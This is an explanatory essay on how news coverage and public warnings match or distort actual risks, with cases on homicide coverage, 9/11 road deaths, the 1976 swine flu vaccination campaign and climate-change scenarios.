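In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how often Americans die from each of 41 causes. To see what those people might have read, the team counted the deaths that a local daily newspaper reported in a year and measured the reports in square inches, leaving out photographs. The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23 per cent fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported homicide 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times the space.

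Two members of the team, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, published a companion article on newspapers in 1979. In a passage that *Charting Death* quotes, they report that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides, yet homicides got about three times as many articles. Homicides therefore got roughly 3,000 times as many articles per death. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long.

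*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), published by Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford, compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with news coverage of them. It includes the twelve leading causes, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. The researchers searched that year's articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website for words connected with each cause. They counted an article only if it used such words more than once, which removed most obituaries. The percentages are shares of the total for these 15 causes, which account for 76 per cent of American deaths. They include a correction made three days after publication, because the first version had counted drug overdoses twice.

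| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of *New York Times* coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% |
| Homicide | under 1% | just over 40% |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% (16 deaths) | 18% |

Fox News gave homicide an even larger share, 52 per cent, according to *What do we die of?*, an article in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*. The three outlets' coverage was otherwise similar, despite their different politics. In a note on the method, Acisu (2025) repeated the search on more than 200 American news sources and got similar results, with more coverage of cancer and slightly less of terrorism.

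The imbalance is real, but the most striking ratios are unreliable. Our World in Data puts terrorism's share of coverage at over 18,000 times its share of deaths. With 16 terrorism deaths out of 2.35 million, the ratio would be about 26,000; the site seems to have rounded the share of deaths up before dividing. Either figure would fall by nine-tenths if terrorists had killed 160 people and coverage had stayed the same. The ratios also compare American deaths with news about events worldwide. A report on a bombing abroad counts towards terrorism, and a report on a war can count towards homicide if it uses the words "kill" and "killing". In 2023 Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Hamas's attack on Israel led to the war in Gaza, so a good part of this coverage had nothing to do with Americans' chances of being murdered.

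Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, searched 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020 for coverage of 14 risks, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Terrorism got 36 articles for every death, nearly 12,000 times the rate for heart disease, which got one article for every 323 deaths. In *Death in the news*, Isch reports one article for every three homicide deaths.

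### Why murders get more coverage than heart attacks

The usual explanation is novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. If journalists were reporting changes in risk, they should write more about a cause in the months when it kills more people. Isch found that they do, but changes in deaths accounted for only about 2 per cent of the changes in coverage. That is strong evidence against the idea that coverage follows changes in risk. It doesn't rule out a preference for unusual events, since every murder is a new event even when murders are falling.

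Tests have given more support to vividness as an explanation for coverage. For *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) had 250 people rate how dramatic they found each of the 41 causes from the 1978 study. He compared their ratings with media coverage in the original American data and in later data from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the more dramatic people found a cause, the more its coverage exceeded what its frequency would predict. But people may find some deaths dramatic partly because they have read about them all their lives, so we can't tell from the ratings which came first.

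None of these studies isolates the effect of blame. A murder, unlike a stroke, usually has a culprit and a trial, and sometimes a police force that failed. Sandman, the risk-communication consultant, would expect this to matter, because people get more upset about risks he describes as coerced, unfair or under someone else's control. The gap in coverage between homicide and suicide also suggests that blame matters, since both are violent and sudden. But editors have other reasons to hold back on suicides, such as the family's privacy and the fear of imitation. And blame can't be essential to coverage, because tornadoes were the eighth most reported cause of death in the 1978 newspaper count, although they kill few people and are nobody's fault.

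In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader theory, the social amplification of risk, about what happens after the first report of a danger. They argued that journalists, officials and ordinary people each pass on some details and leave out others, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People's reactions, such as boycotts or demands for new laws, then become news themselves. When doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States, Twitter posts mentioning the disease rose from 100 a minute to 6,000, and some falsely claimed that it spread through the air.

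The psychologists Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills tested part of the theory in 2018 with an experiment like the game of Chinese whispers. The first person in each chain read balanced information about a risk and wrote a message for the next, who wrote one for the person after that. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially when people dreaded the subject. Showing people the original information again didn't correct this. The experiment supports one step of the theory, but it studied volunteers writing to each other, not newsrooms, so it can't show how much of the imbalance in newspapers comes from amplification.

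### The case against a newspaper that follows the death statistics

If a newspaper covered causes of death in proportion to the number of people they kill, heart disease and cancer would take up more than two-fifths of that coverage every day. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) attributes the current mismatch to what audiences want, since not many people care that mortality rates are the same as yesterday. It adds that people benefit from knowing that life is not always getting worse. Nieman Lab (2019) asks how much anyone can say about kidney disease to readers who expect updates by the minute. Even Our World in Data's researchers, who concede that a newspaper with proportional coverage would soon go out of business, don't want coverage to match deaths exactly.

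Death counts are also a poor measure of what people need to know. They give the same weight to a death at 20 as to a death at 90, and they leave out whether anyone could have prevented it. They also reflect the effects of the response, like the flood forecast for the town with the levee. Terrorists killed 16 people in 2023 in a country with airport screening and police who look for plots, and nobody knows how many they would have killed without those measures. News coverage and other public attention to a cause can also reduce deaths from it. In an earlier version of the Our World in Data article, Ritchie (2019) reasons that people who look up cancer symptoms may go to a doctor and survive.

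This is a good argument against strict proportion, but it doesn't justify current coverage. If news should cover things people can act on, a murder three states away is a poor choice, because readers can do nothing about it, whereas they could have their blood pressure checked this week. By the reaction standard, heart disease probably deserves more than 2.8 per cent of the coverage, but far less than 29 per cent, because the twentieth reminder to get a blood-pressure test adds very little.

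Journalists can also make news out of a death rate that hardly changes by comparing it with a lower one. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Scientists urge journalists to acknowledge ‘missing Americans’ lost to early death epidemic* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with the "missing Americans," those who would still be alive if the United States had the death rates of other wealthy countries. White Americans in their 20s and 30s die at three times the rate of their counterparts in those countries, and Black Americans at five times the average. Bor, the researcher behind the figures, wants journalists to report them to build the political will to act. This argument is based on the reaction the deaths call for, and it is reasonable because other countries' lower death rates suggest that many of the deaths are preventable.

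The remedies that articles mention may matter as much as the number of articles. Isch's team read about 100 articles on each risk and noted which kinds of prevention they mentioned. Articles about sensational risks often discussed laws and policing, while those about chronic illness mostly discussed diet, exercise and other personal habits. Readers of both might well conclude that governments can help prevent murder but not diabetes.

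Road safety is an encouraging precedent, because car crashes are among the most familiar dangers. Sandman credits much of the progress to campaigners who made people angry or embarrassed about bad driving, rather than to statistics. Mothers Against Drunk Driving helped make drunk driving shameful, and many parents began to wear seat belts because their children had learned at school to make a fuss if they didn't.

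### Whether skewed coverage produces skewed fear

Critics of the imbalance mainly complain that it makes people afraid of the wrong things and that governments then spend money on those fears. Our World in Data cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 33 per cent of Americans who often followed local crime news were "extremely concerned" about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10 per cent of those who rarely or never followed it. The survey can't show that the news caused the worry, since worried people and people who live in dangerous places have more reason to follow crime news.

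Gallup's polls are better evidence that many people have the facts wrong. In 23 of its 27 surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a great deal over the period. Nearly six in ten Americans still call international terrorism a critical threat, but that is not clearly a mistake, because there could be a small chance of a very large attack even after two decades with few deaths.

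Psychology textbooks have long taught that people overestimate how many deaths dramatic causes produce because the media cover them heavily. Pachur traced this claim almost entirely to the 1978 study, which included no statistical test of it. When he tested it, he found the bias in the American data but not in the German or Swiss data. The three data sets combined were about seven times more likely if the bias did not exist than if it did. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among their own family and acquaintances, not the deaths reported in the media.

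The samples were small, between 45 and 85 people, and Pachur compared only how people ranked the causes. He also studied beliefs about frequency rather than fear, and someone may know that plane crashes are rare and still be afraid of flying. Pachur says that the media may affect how worried people are. But his results are evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that readers take the number of articles as a count of deaths.

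### Road deaths after September 2001

Fear can do harm even when people know the odds. After hijackers killed about 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided planes, and some drove instead. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that this led to 1,595 extra road deaths over the next 12 months, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked flights.

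The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer first checked whether Americans travelled differently after the September 11 attacks. Air travel was 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12 per cent lower in December. Before the attacks, Americans had been driving 0.9 per cent more than the year before. For the next 12 months they drove about 3 per cent more, and then the growth fell back to 0.5 per cent. In the last three months of 2001, the increase was largest on rural interstate highways, at 5.2 per cent, as one would expect if people were driving long distances instead of flying.

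He then estimated the deaths:

- As a baseline, he took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000.
- He added nine a month, because 2001 had been running slightly above that average before the attacks.
- From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline.
- Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which makes 1,595 deaths.

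Gigerenzer attributes every death above the baseline to people avoiding flying, though he warns that a study of this kind can't exclude all other explanations. A rough check suggests that his figure may be too high. Driving grew by about 2 percentage points more than before, and around 42,000 people a year died on American roads. At the usual rate, 2 per cent more driving would mean about 840 more deaths, roughly half his estimate. Stress may account for some of the rest, since deaths per mile driven also rose, especially in the Northeast. But much of the increase in deaths was on local roads, where hardly anyone would be replacing a flight, and some people may have driven to avoid the new airport security queues rather than out of fear.

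Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, made higher estimates that allowed for weather, road conditions and longer trends. They put the extra deaths at 327 a month in late 2001, about as many as Gigerenzer counted for October to December together, and at up to 2,300 in all. The true number is very uncertain, but it was probably at least in the hundreds.

People who drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks chose the more dangerous option, even if they had good reason to be frightened. By Gigerenzer's figures, a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles is about as dangerous as driving 12 miles. Driving the whole way, about 3,000 miles, is therefore about 250 times as dangerous as flying. Nobody could be sure in October 2001 that the hijackings were over, but flying would have had to become about 250 times riskier before driving was safer.

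The road deaths do not prove that excessive coverage kills, though they are often cited as proof. Nobody compared people who watched a lot of television news with people who watched little, and even restrained coverage of the attacks would have frightened travellers. Spain's experience suggests that the alternatives people have also matter. In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people, and for two months Spaniards took fewer trains. But they did not drive more, and road deaths went down. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and that decades of terrorism had made one more attack less of a shock.

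His remedy is to tell the public how dangerous driving is compared with flying. This is more useful than a rule about how many articles to run for an editor who decides coverage by the reaction a danger calls for. The attacks deserved enormous coverage on almost any view, and a sentence about the risk of driving would have taken up very little of it.

### The extinction event and the car crash

Even an accurate comparison of risks may not change what people do, and an inaccurate one can spread widely. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), claimed that a typical person is over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. That claim relied on the Stern Review's assumption of a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year.

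Stern thought the only good reason to give future people's welfare less weight than our own was that they might never exist. Assuming a high chance of extinction is cautious for this purpose, because it reduces the value of future benefits and so weakens the case for cutting emissions now. The same number is alarming when it appears in a headline about the risk of dying.

If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, humanity has a 0.999 chance of surviving a year. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.905, which leaves a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016) gives an American's risk of dying in a car crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The yearly risk of extinction would then be about nine times the risk of a fatal crash, more than the "five times"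 the report claimed. The report's figure makes sense if the typical person lives anywhere in the world, since road crashes killed about 17 people in every 100,000 worldwide each year. *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article* (Mehta, 2016) also attacked the report's handling of probability, but the bigger problem was the 0.1 per cent it started from.

Nobody can check that number the way they can check a road-death rate. If the risk had been 0.1 per cent a year since the first atomic bombs in 1945, humanity would have had a 93 per cent chance of surviving until 2016, so its survival is almost no evidence of whether the figure is right. Over the past 10,000 years, the same risk would have left about a one in 22,000 chance of survival. The figure could therefore be right only if most of the danger is recent. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, describes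 "deep uncertainty" about such estimates, because the events have been extremely rare or have never happened.

A full-page quotation in the report called the 0.1 per cent an "estimate", though the main text was worded more carefully. *The Atlantic* published its article on 29 April 2016, and *Fortune* repeated the comparison five days later. A critic on the blogging site Tumblr went back to the Stern Review and found the mistake. The Global Priorities Project linked to the critic's post in its correction and got *The Atlantic* to change its text, but the magazine's own note gave the assumed chance as .01 a year, ten times too high.

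Other numbers have been misread in the same way. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put some assumptions about a flu pandemic into a computer program, which calculated 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Sandman recounts that many news outlets reported this range as the CDC's prediction. Car-crash statistics count actual deaths, and putting an assumed figure beside them makes it look like a count too.

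Sandman thinks the Project's main argument still holds after the correction, since people take precautions against car crashes without expecting to have one and could do the same for catastrophes. He is right that the argument doesn't depend on the 0.1 per cent figure. But a reader who ranked dangers by likelihood would have put extinction well above car crashes on 29 April, and after the correction would not have known where to rank it, although the danger had not changed.

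## The 1976 swine flu campaign, a warning judged by the reaction to it

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the United States against a new flu virus. Doctors had found it in 13 soldiers at one army camp, one of whom had died. More than 40 million people got the shot, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the campaign in December after some recipients became paralysed. In the story about extinction and car crashes, an assumption reached the public as if it were an estimate, whereas the government's advisers in 1976 had estimates but kept them to themselves.

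Most of what is known about their private views comes from *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review that the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned. Richard Neustadt, who studied the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, interviewed as many of the participants as they could reach.

### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Tests showed that many had Victoria flu, the usual strain at the time, but on 12 February the CDC's laboratory identified swine flu in four men, including the one who died. Blood samples suggested as many as 500 recruits had caught it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the number at more than 200. Either figure meant the virus was spreading from person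 to person, whereas for decades almost everyone known to have caught swine flu had been in contact with pigs.

Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the virus. Many specialists also thought that flu pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years, and Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected, had just warned in the *New York Times* that the next was coming soon. He based this on three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968. Over the previous 250 years, the gaps between definite pandemics had ranged from 10 to 49 years.

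The CDC announced the discovery on 19 February, and NBC illustrated the news with photographs of people wearing masks in 1918. CDC officials later complained that journalists had dwelt too much on 1918. But the CDC's own briefing had included the comparison, and as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, the Fort Dix outbreak was hardly news without it. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) also describes 1918 as looming over the officials who made the decision. By March, investigators had looked for the virus elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other outbreak.

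### How a possible pandemic came to sound likely

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely, but most of the others seem to have put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent. Advisers recalled that range after the pandemic had failed to appear, so their estimates in March may have been higher. Nobody gave a figure aloud at the meeting, because the advisers regarded such numbers as personal judgment, not science, and thought it unprofessional to offer them to laymen, who might misunderstand. David Sencer, the CDC's director, and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of having refused to give the president a figure.

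Without a number, the wording grew stronger as the warning moved up through the government.

| Date in 1976 | Who | The chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most advisers, privately | 2 to 20 per cent |
| 13 March | Sencer, in a memo written for the president | "a strong possibility" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
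| 24 March | Ford, to the public | "a very real possibility" |
| April | Cooper, to Congress | "a good likelihood" |

Mathews had doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled. He was assuming that the virus would spread and that it would be as deadly as in 1918, though neither was certain. If each had a 2 per cent chance, the chance of both was one in 2,500. Few of the advisers expected the virus to be so deadly, since swine flu had been mild in the 1920s and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu.

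Ford was more careful, telling the public that "no one knows exactly how serious this threat could be". Before announcing the campaign, he had asked a room of experts whether anyone objected and offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody spoke. One of them later regretted not telling him to hold off vaccinating until the threat was clearly real.

A probability estimate might not have changed the decision in March. When Mathews asked for the probability, Cooper's deputy answered "Unknown", and Mathews took that to mean more than zero. He told the reviewers that, after a pandemic, no politician could explain to voters that a 2 or 5 per cent chance had not been worth the money.

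But by July an estimate of the probability would have been useful. No new cases had appeared for months, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely every week. Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed. Cooper replied, accurately, that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. A drop from, say, 10 per cent to 1 per cent would have given Ford a reason to reconsider, but he had no estimate that could show one.

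### Forty million vaccinations

The campaign nearly ended before it began because insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. Congress was reluctant to help them until early August, when people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of an unknown disease. For a few days, swine flu was a suspected cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out, but by 12 August Ford had signed a law that let people sue the government instead of the manufacturers.

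Vaccination started on 1 October, mostly for adults, because trials had shown that one dose worked poorly in children. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after getting shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination. Donald Millar, who ran the campaign at the CDC, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day, so some were bound to die soon after a shot. He would have reassured more people by saying so before the campaign began.

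In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition in which the immune system damages the nerves and causes paralysis. *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza* gives the usual rate as about two cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 800 of 40 million people would develop it in a year without the vaccine, and the CDC had to work out whether vaccinated people were getting it more often. By January 1977 its data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times more likely. The risk was still only about one in 105,000, and the risk of dying one in 2 million, which is about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, gives one extra case per 100,000 among more than 45 million people, or about 450.

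The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, before anyone had properly measured the vaccine's risk of causing Guillain-Barré syndrome. Officials felt they could not ask people for consent when they could not tell them the risk, and there was no swine flu to weigh against it. Sencer and Millar argue that if the virus had been spreading, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed this risk. *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination* gives their view some support. Flu may also cause the syndrome, so in the simulation vaccination lowered people's overall risk of it when more than 5 per cent of them would otherwise catch flu and the vaccine was more than 60 per cent effective. The vaccine could therefore raise or lower the risk of paralysis, depending on whether the pandemic came.

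### Whether a small chance justified the warning

A chance of 2 to 20 per cent is high for a national disaster. Asteroid 2024 YR4 made headlines around the world with a chance of impact that peaked at about 3 per cent, and it threatened one city at most. By the likelihood standard, Americans should have heard a lot about swine flu in March and less each month after that. Instead, attention grew, and at the end of August, after six months without an outbreak, Gallup reported that 93 per cent of Americans had heard of the vaccination programme.

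Judging the warning by the reaction it called for requires an estimate of what vaccination would achieve. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. A 2 per cent chance of another like it means 1,200 expected deaths, and if vaccinating the whole country prevented 60 per cent of them, it would save 720 lives on average. Vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100 through Guillain-Barré syndrome. These figures are rough and leave out non-fatal paralysis and the money spent, but they suggest that vaccinating everyone was better than doing nothing, even at 2 per cent, the bottom of the advisers' range. The warning can therefore be justified without assuming a pandemic like that of 1918. It was reasonable given what people knew in March, though Sencer and Cooper should have made clear that the pandemic would probably not happen.

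The advisers did less well at weighing the drawbacks of the response. One of them, Reuel Stallones, explained their reasoning with a grid of four boxes, one for each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and vaccination programme or no programme. He counted avoidable harm only in the box for a pandemic without a programme, which amounts to setting C at zero in the formula for the benefit of attention.

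The false alarm disrupted the supply of vaccine against Victoria flu even before anyone was paralysed. Manufacturers stopped making Victoria vaccine so that they could make swine flu vaccine, and mixed the Victoria doses they already had with the new vaccine. When the government halted the campaign, it therefore also withdrew the Victoria vaccine meant for old and chronically ill people. Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home on 29 January 1977, and Califano didn't release the mixed doses until 8 February.

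### Making the vaccine without giving it

Besides vaccinating everyone or doing nothing, the government could have made the vaccine and stored it. At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and had to secure their supply within about two weeks, so the government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine. It could have decided later whether to inject it, but Sencer combined the two decisions in his memo as a single choice of "go or no go".

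Sencer had serious reasons not to wait. A flu shot takes two weeks to work, while an infected person falls ill within days, and air travel could carry the virus across the country. CDC officials thought vaccinating the population would take two to three months and a pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, had stood beside Ford at the announcement, but by June he wanted to wait. He proposed training local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. One state commissioner, who had held back on the campaign, later said the state could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks.

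The campaign's speed supports Sencer. In the second week of November, clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that rate, they would have needed 23 weeks to use the 146 million doses planned for adults. People would surely have gone to the clinics faster if others had been dying of swine flu, but probably not fast enough to make waiting safe.

Suppose that vaccinating everyone in advance would save 36,000 lives in a pandemic like that of 1957, and that waiting for an outbreak would save only half as many. Waiting would then lose 18,000 lives if the pandemic came and avoid about 100 vaccine deaths if it didn't, so vaccinating early is better whenever the chance of a pandemic is above about one in 180. With a chance of at least 2 per cent, early vaccination was defensible on deaths alone. Neustadt and Fineberg disagree, calling it a mistake to take all-out action without a manifest danger.

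But Ford did not have to choose in March, because there was no vaccine yet. The first deliveries were due in June, and nobody got a shot until October. He could have ordered the vaccine, let the states make their plans, and said that he would decide later whether to use it. Alexander recommended much the same in a letter to Sencer that spring, suggesting caution if there was no sign of further outbreaks by September. By then, winter in the southern hemisphere would have shown whether the virus was spreading there, and it was not. Nobody recorded how far the specialists' odds had fallen by October, so it is hard to say whether they were below one in 180, but they were low enough to justify asking.

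The best argument against deciding in stages is that people lose interest. State officials told the CDC in June that if they paused their planning, they would not soon regain momentum. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest addressing this by naming a trigger in advance, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Astronomers use similar thresholds for asteroids. A trigger would have given the states a reason to stay ready, and the public would have known that storing vaccine was part of the plan. Ford instead promised enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child", so any later pause would have looked like a retreat. The main fault was this early commitment to injecting everyone, more than the warning or the decision to make so much vaccine.

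### What happened to public trust

The evidence that the 1976 campaign caused lasting distrust of flu vaccination is thin, though people often cite the campaign as proof that false alarms destroy trust. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a plausible claim that it set off "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". Neustadt and Fineberg, however, thought the effect on the general public was small and might even prove positive, because millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time. They added that nobody had good information.

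Polls showed fewer people intending to get the shot after the Pittsburgh deaths, but they are weak evidence of what people thought years later. It is also unclear which part of the episode would have damaged trust. Klein reports in an article for History.com that Sencer and Millar blamed the law protecting the manufacturers for undermining confidence in the vaccine. They had run the campaign, so they had some reason to prefer that explanation. Vietnam and Watergate had already reduced trust in American institutions, which makes any separate effect of swine flu hard to measure. Surveys from before and after 1976 would help, especially alongside surveys from Britain, which vaccinated only high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile.

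The effect on specialists is easier to show. During the 2009 flu pandemic, health agencies watched closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome because of what had happened in 1976. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, a study of seven European countries, found that the syndrome was about twice as common in the six weeks after vaccination as at other times. For flu vaccines in general, *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* cites pooled estimates of a 15 to 22 per cent increase, but most of the studies it covers are consistent with no increase.

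Journalists and politicians in Washington became more suspicious too. A television science reporter told the reviewers that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency reporters widely trusted, and that it had "lost its innocence". In early 1978 the government asked Congress for $15 million to help the states vaccinate people at high risk from Russian flu, which had already reached the United States. Some members of a Senate health subcommittee scoffed that the plan came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

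## Climate change, a likely danger whose worst outcomes are uncertain

Climate change is already happening and the uncertainty is about how far it will go, whereas the officials who dealt with swine flu in 1976 faced a single event that might never happen. Some effects of climate change are almost certain, others are unlikely, and nobody has a reliable probability for the worst, such as the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. If public attention should depend on likelihood, some of these outcomes deserve a great deal of it and others hardly any, even though the same emissions cause them all.

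### How likely different amounts of warming are

The world has warmed by more than 1°C since the late nineteenth century, and heatwaves have become hotter and more frequent. Further warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and how strongly the climate responds. Scientists measure that response by climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimates it at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

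In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) ran several possible future emissions paths through 841 versions of a simple climate model, which together cover the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity. The table gives some of the results, with warming measured from the 1850–1900 average.

| Climate policy | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cut emissions as fast as is plausible | Warming passes 1.5°C | about 90% |
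| Governments cut emissions as fast as is plausible | Warming passes 2°C | about 30% |
| Governments keep their 2025 policies | More than 2°C in 2100 | over 95% |
| Governments keep their 2025 policies | More than 3°C in 2100 | a little under 50% |
| Governments keep their 2025 policies | More than 4°C in 2100 | about 3% |
| Governments keep their 2025 policies | More than 4°C by 2150 | about 25% |
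| Governments abandon many policies | More than 4°C by 2150 | about 60% |
| Governments abandon many policies | More than 5°C by 2150 | about 20% |

If coverage should depend on likelihood, newspapers should write a lot about 2°C of warming this century and rather little about 4°C. If policies stay as they are, 4°C by 2100 is about as likely as an Earth impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 was at the peak of that scare. But 4°C of warming would affect everyone, not just one city, so an editor who goes by expected harm would treat the two risks very differently.

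Each of these percentages is the chance of an outcome if governments follow a certain policy, so anyone who wants an overall probability of 4°C must also predict decades of elections and energy prices. The researchers who designed the emissions paths refused to do that. They think the attempts so far depend on subjective judgments that few of their colleagues share. A climate forecaster has the same problem as the forecaster in the levee town.

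There is no probability of collapse or extinction that most specialists accept, not even a conditional one, and climate scientists, unlike many AI researchers, don't usually offer personal estimates. Without a probability, a strict likelihood standard can't be used to decide how much attention a danger should get.

### The end of the worst-case scenario

For about fifteen years, many of the most frightening climate studies used an emissions scenario called RCP8.5, or its successor, SSP5-8.5. Both assumed that the world would burn far more coal, and Hausfather calculates that they would bring 4.6 to 4.9°C of warming by 2100. The Swedish journalist Anders Bolling writes that the scenario shaped research and alarming headlines for years (*FN-forskare skrotar värsta klimatscenariot*, 2026).

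In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues described the scenarios that will inform the IPCC's next report, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, and left this one out. They write that emissions that high "have become implausible" because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have not been rising fast enough to reach that level. The highest of the new scenarios leads to about 3.3°C of warming in 2100.

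President Donald Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE" on 17 May, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. He also wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong, according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster's *On the death of RCP8.5*. Prater (2026), in *Factcheck*, calls Trump's claims false. The IPCC uses emissions scenarios such as RCP8.5 but did not design the new set, and RCP8.5 was meant to explore how bad things could get, not to predict what would happen. Mistaking it for a prediction was partly understandable, because researchers and journalists had often called it "business as usual", a label Hausfather objected to in 2020.

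RCP8.5 may have been partly a false alarm and partly a warning that people heeded. SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies do. Hausfather roughly estimates that 0.7°C of the difference, or about two-fifths, comes from progress in reducing emissions, and he attributes the rest to the scenario never having been very likely. It is harder to say how much of that progress came from public alarm, since solar panels and batteries also got cheaper for industrial reasons.

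In the same revision, the most hopeful scenario became less hopeful because emissions didn't start falling quickly after 2020. Even the lowest new scenario has warming peak at about 1.8°C before it drops back close to 1.5°C. Warming could also still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than scientists expect, according to the *cmip7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the research programme that oversees the modelling. A headline about a scientific retreat is more exciting, but less accurate, than one saying that both the best and the worst cases now look less likely.

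### "Balanced" coverage in American newspapers

Public attention to a danger includes what readers learn from newspapers about how likely it is, as well as how much newspapers write about it. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied this in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They sampled 636 of 3,543 news articles about global warming from 1988 to 2002 and noted how each treated the causes of warming and what to do about it.

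Of the 340 articles that discussed causes, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, an emphasis Boykoff and Boykoff consider closest to what scientists thought. About 6 per cent presented only the case for a human contribution, and 6 per cent mainly cast doubt on it.

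In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution to climate change. Coverage moved towards the even split from 1990, although the scientific evidence was getting stronger. Boykoff and Boykoff think this happened partly because a small group of sceptics had become skilled at getting into the news. In 1998 someone leaked an industry group's plan to spend $600,000 on influencing journalists. The group intended to measure its success partly by the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science.

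Boykoff and Boykoff also report that 78 per cent of the 367 articles about what to do gave similar attention to urgent and cautious options, or to compulsory and voluntary ones. They count this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate, compulsory action. This half of the study is less convincing. The Inkstain blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that journalists reported the science badly but objects that the study confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. Scientists can establish that burning coal warms the planet, but whether to tax or ban it also depends on who would pay and what voters value. A newspaper that gave both sides of that dispute may have been reporting it accurately.

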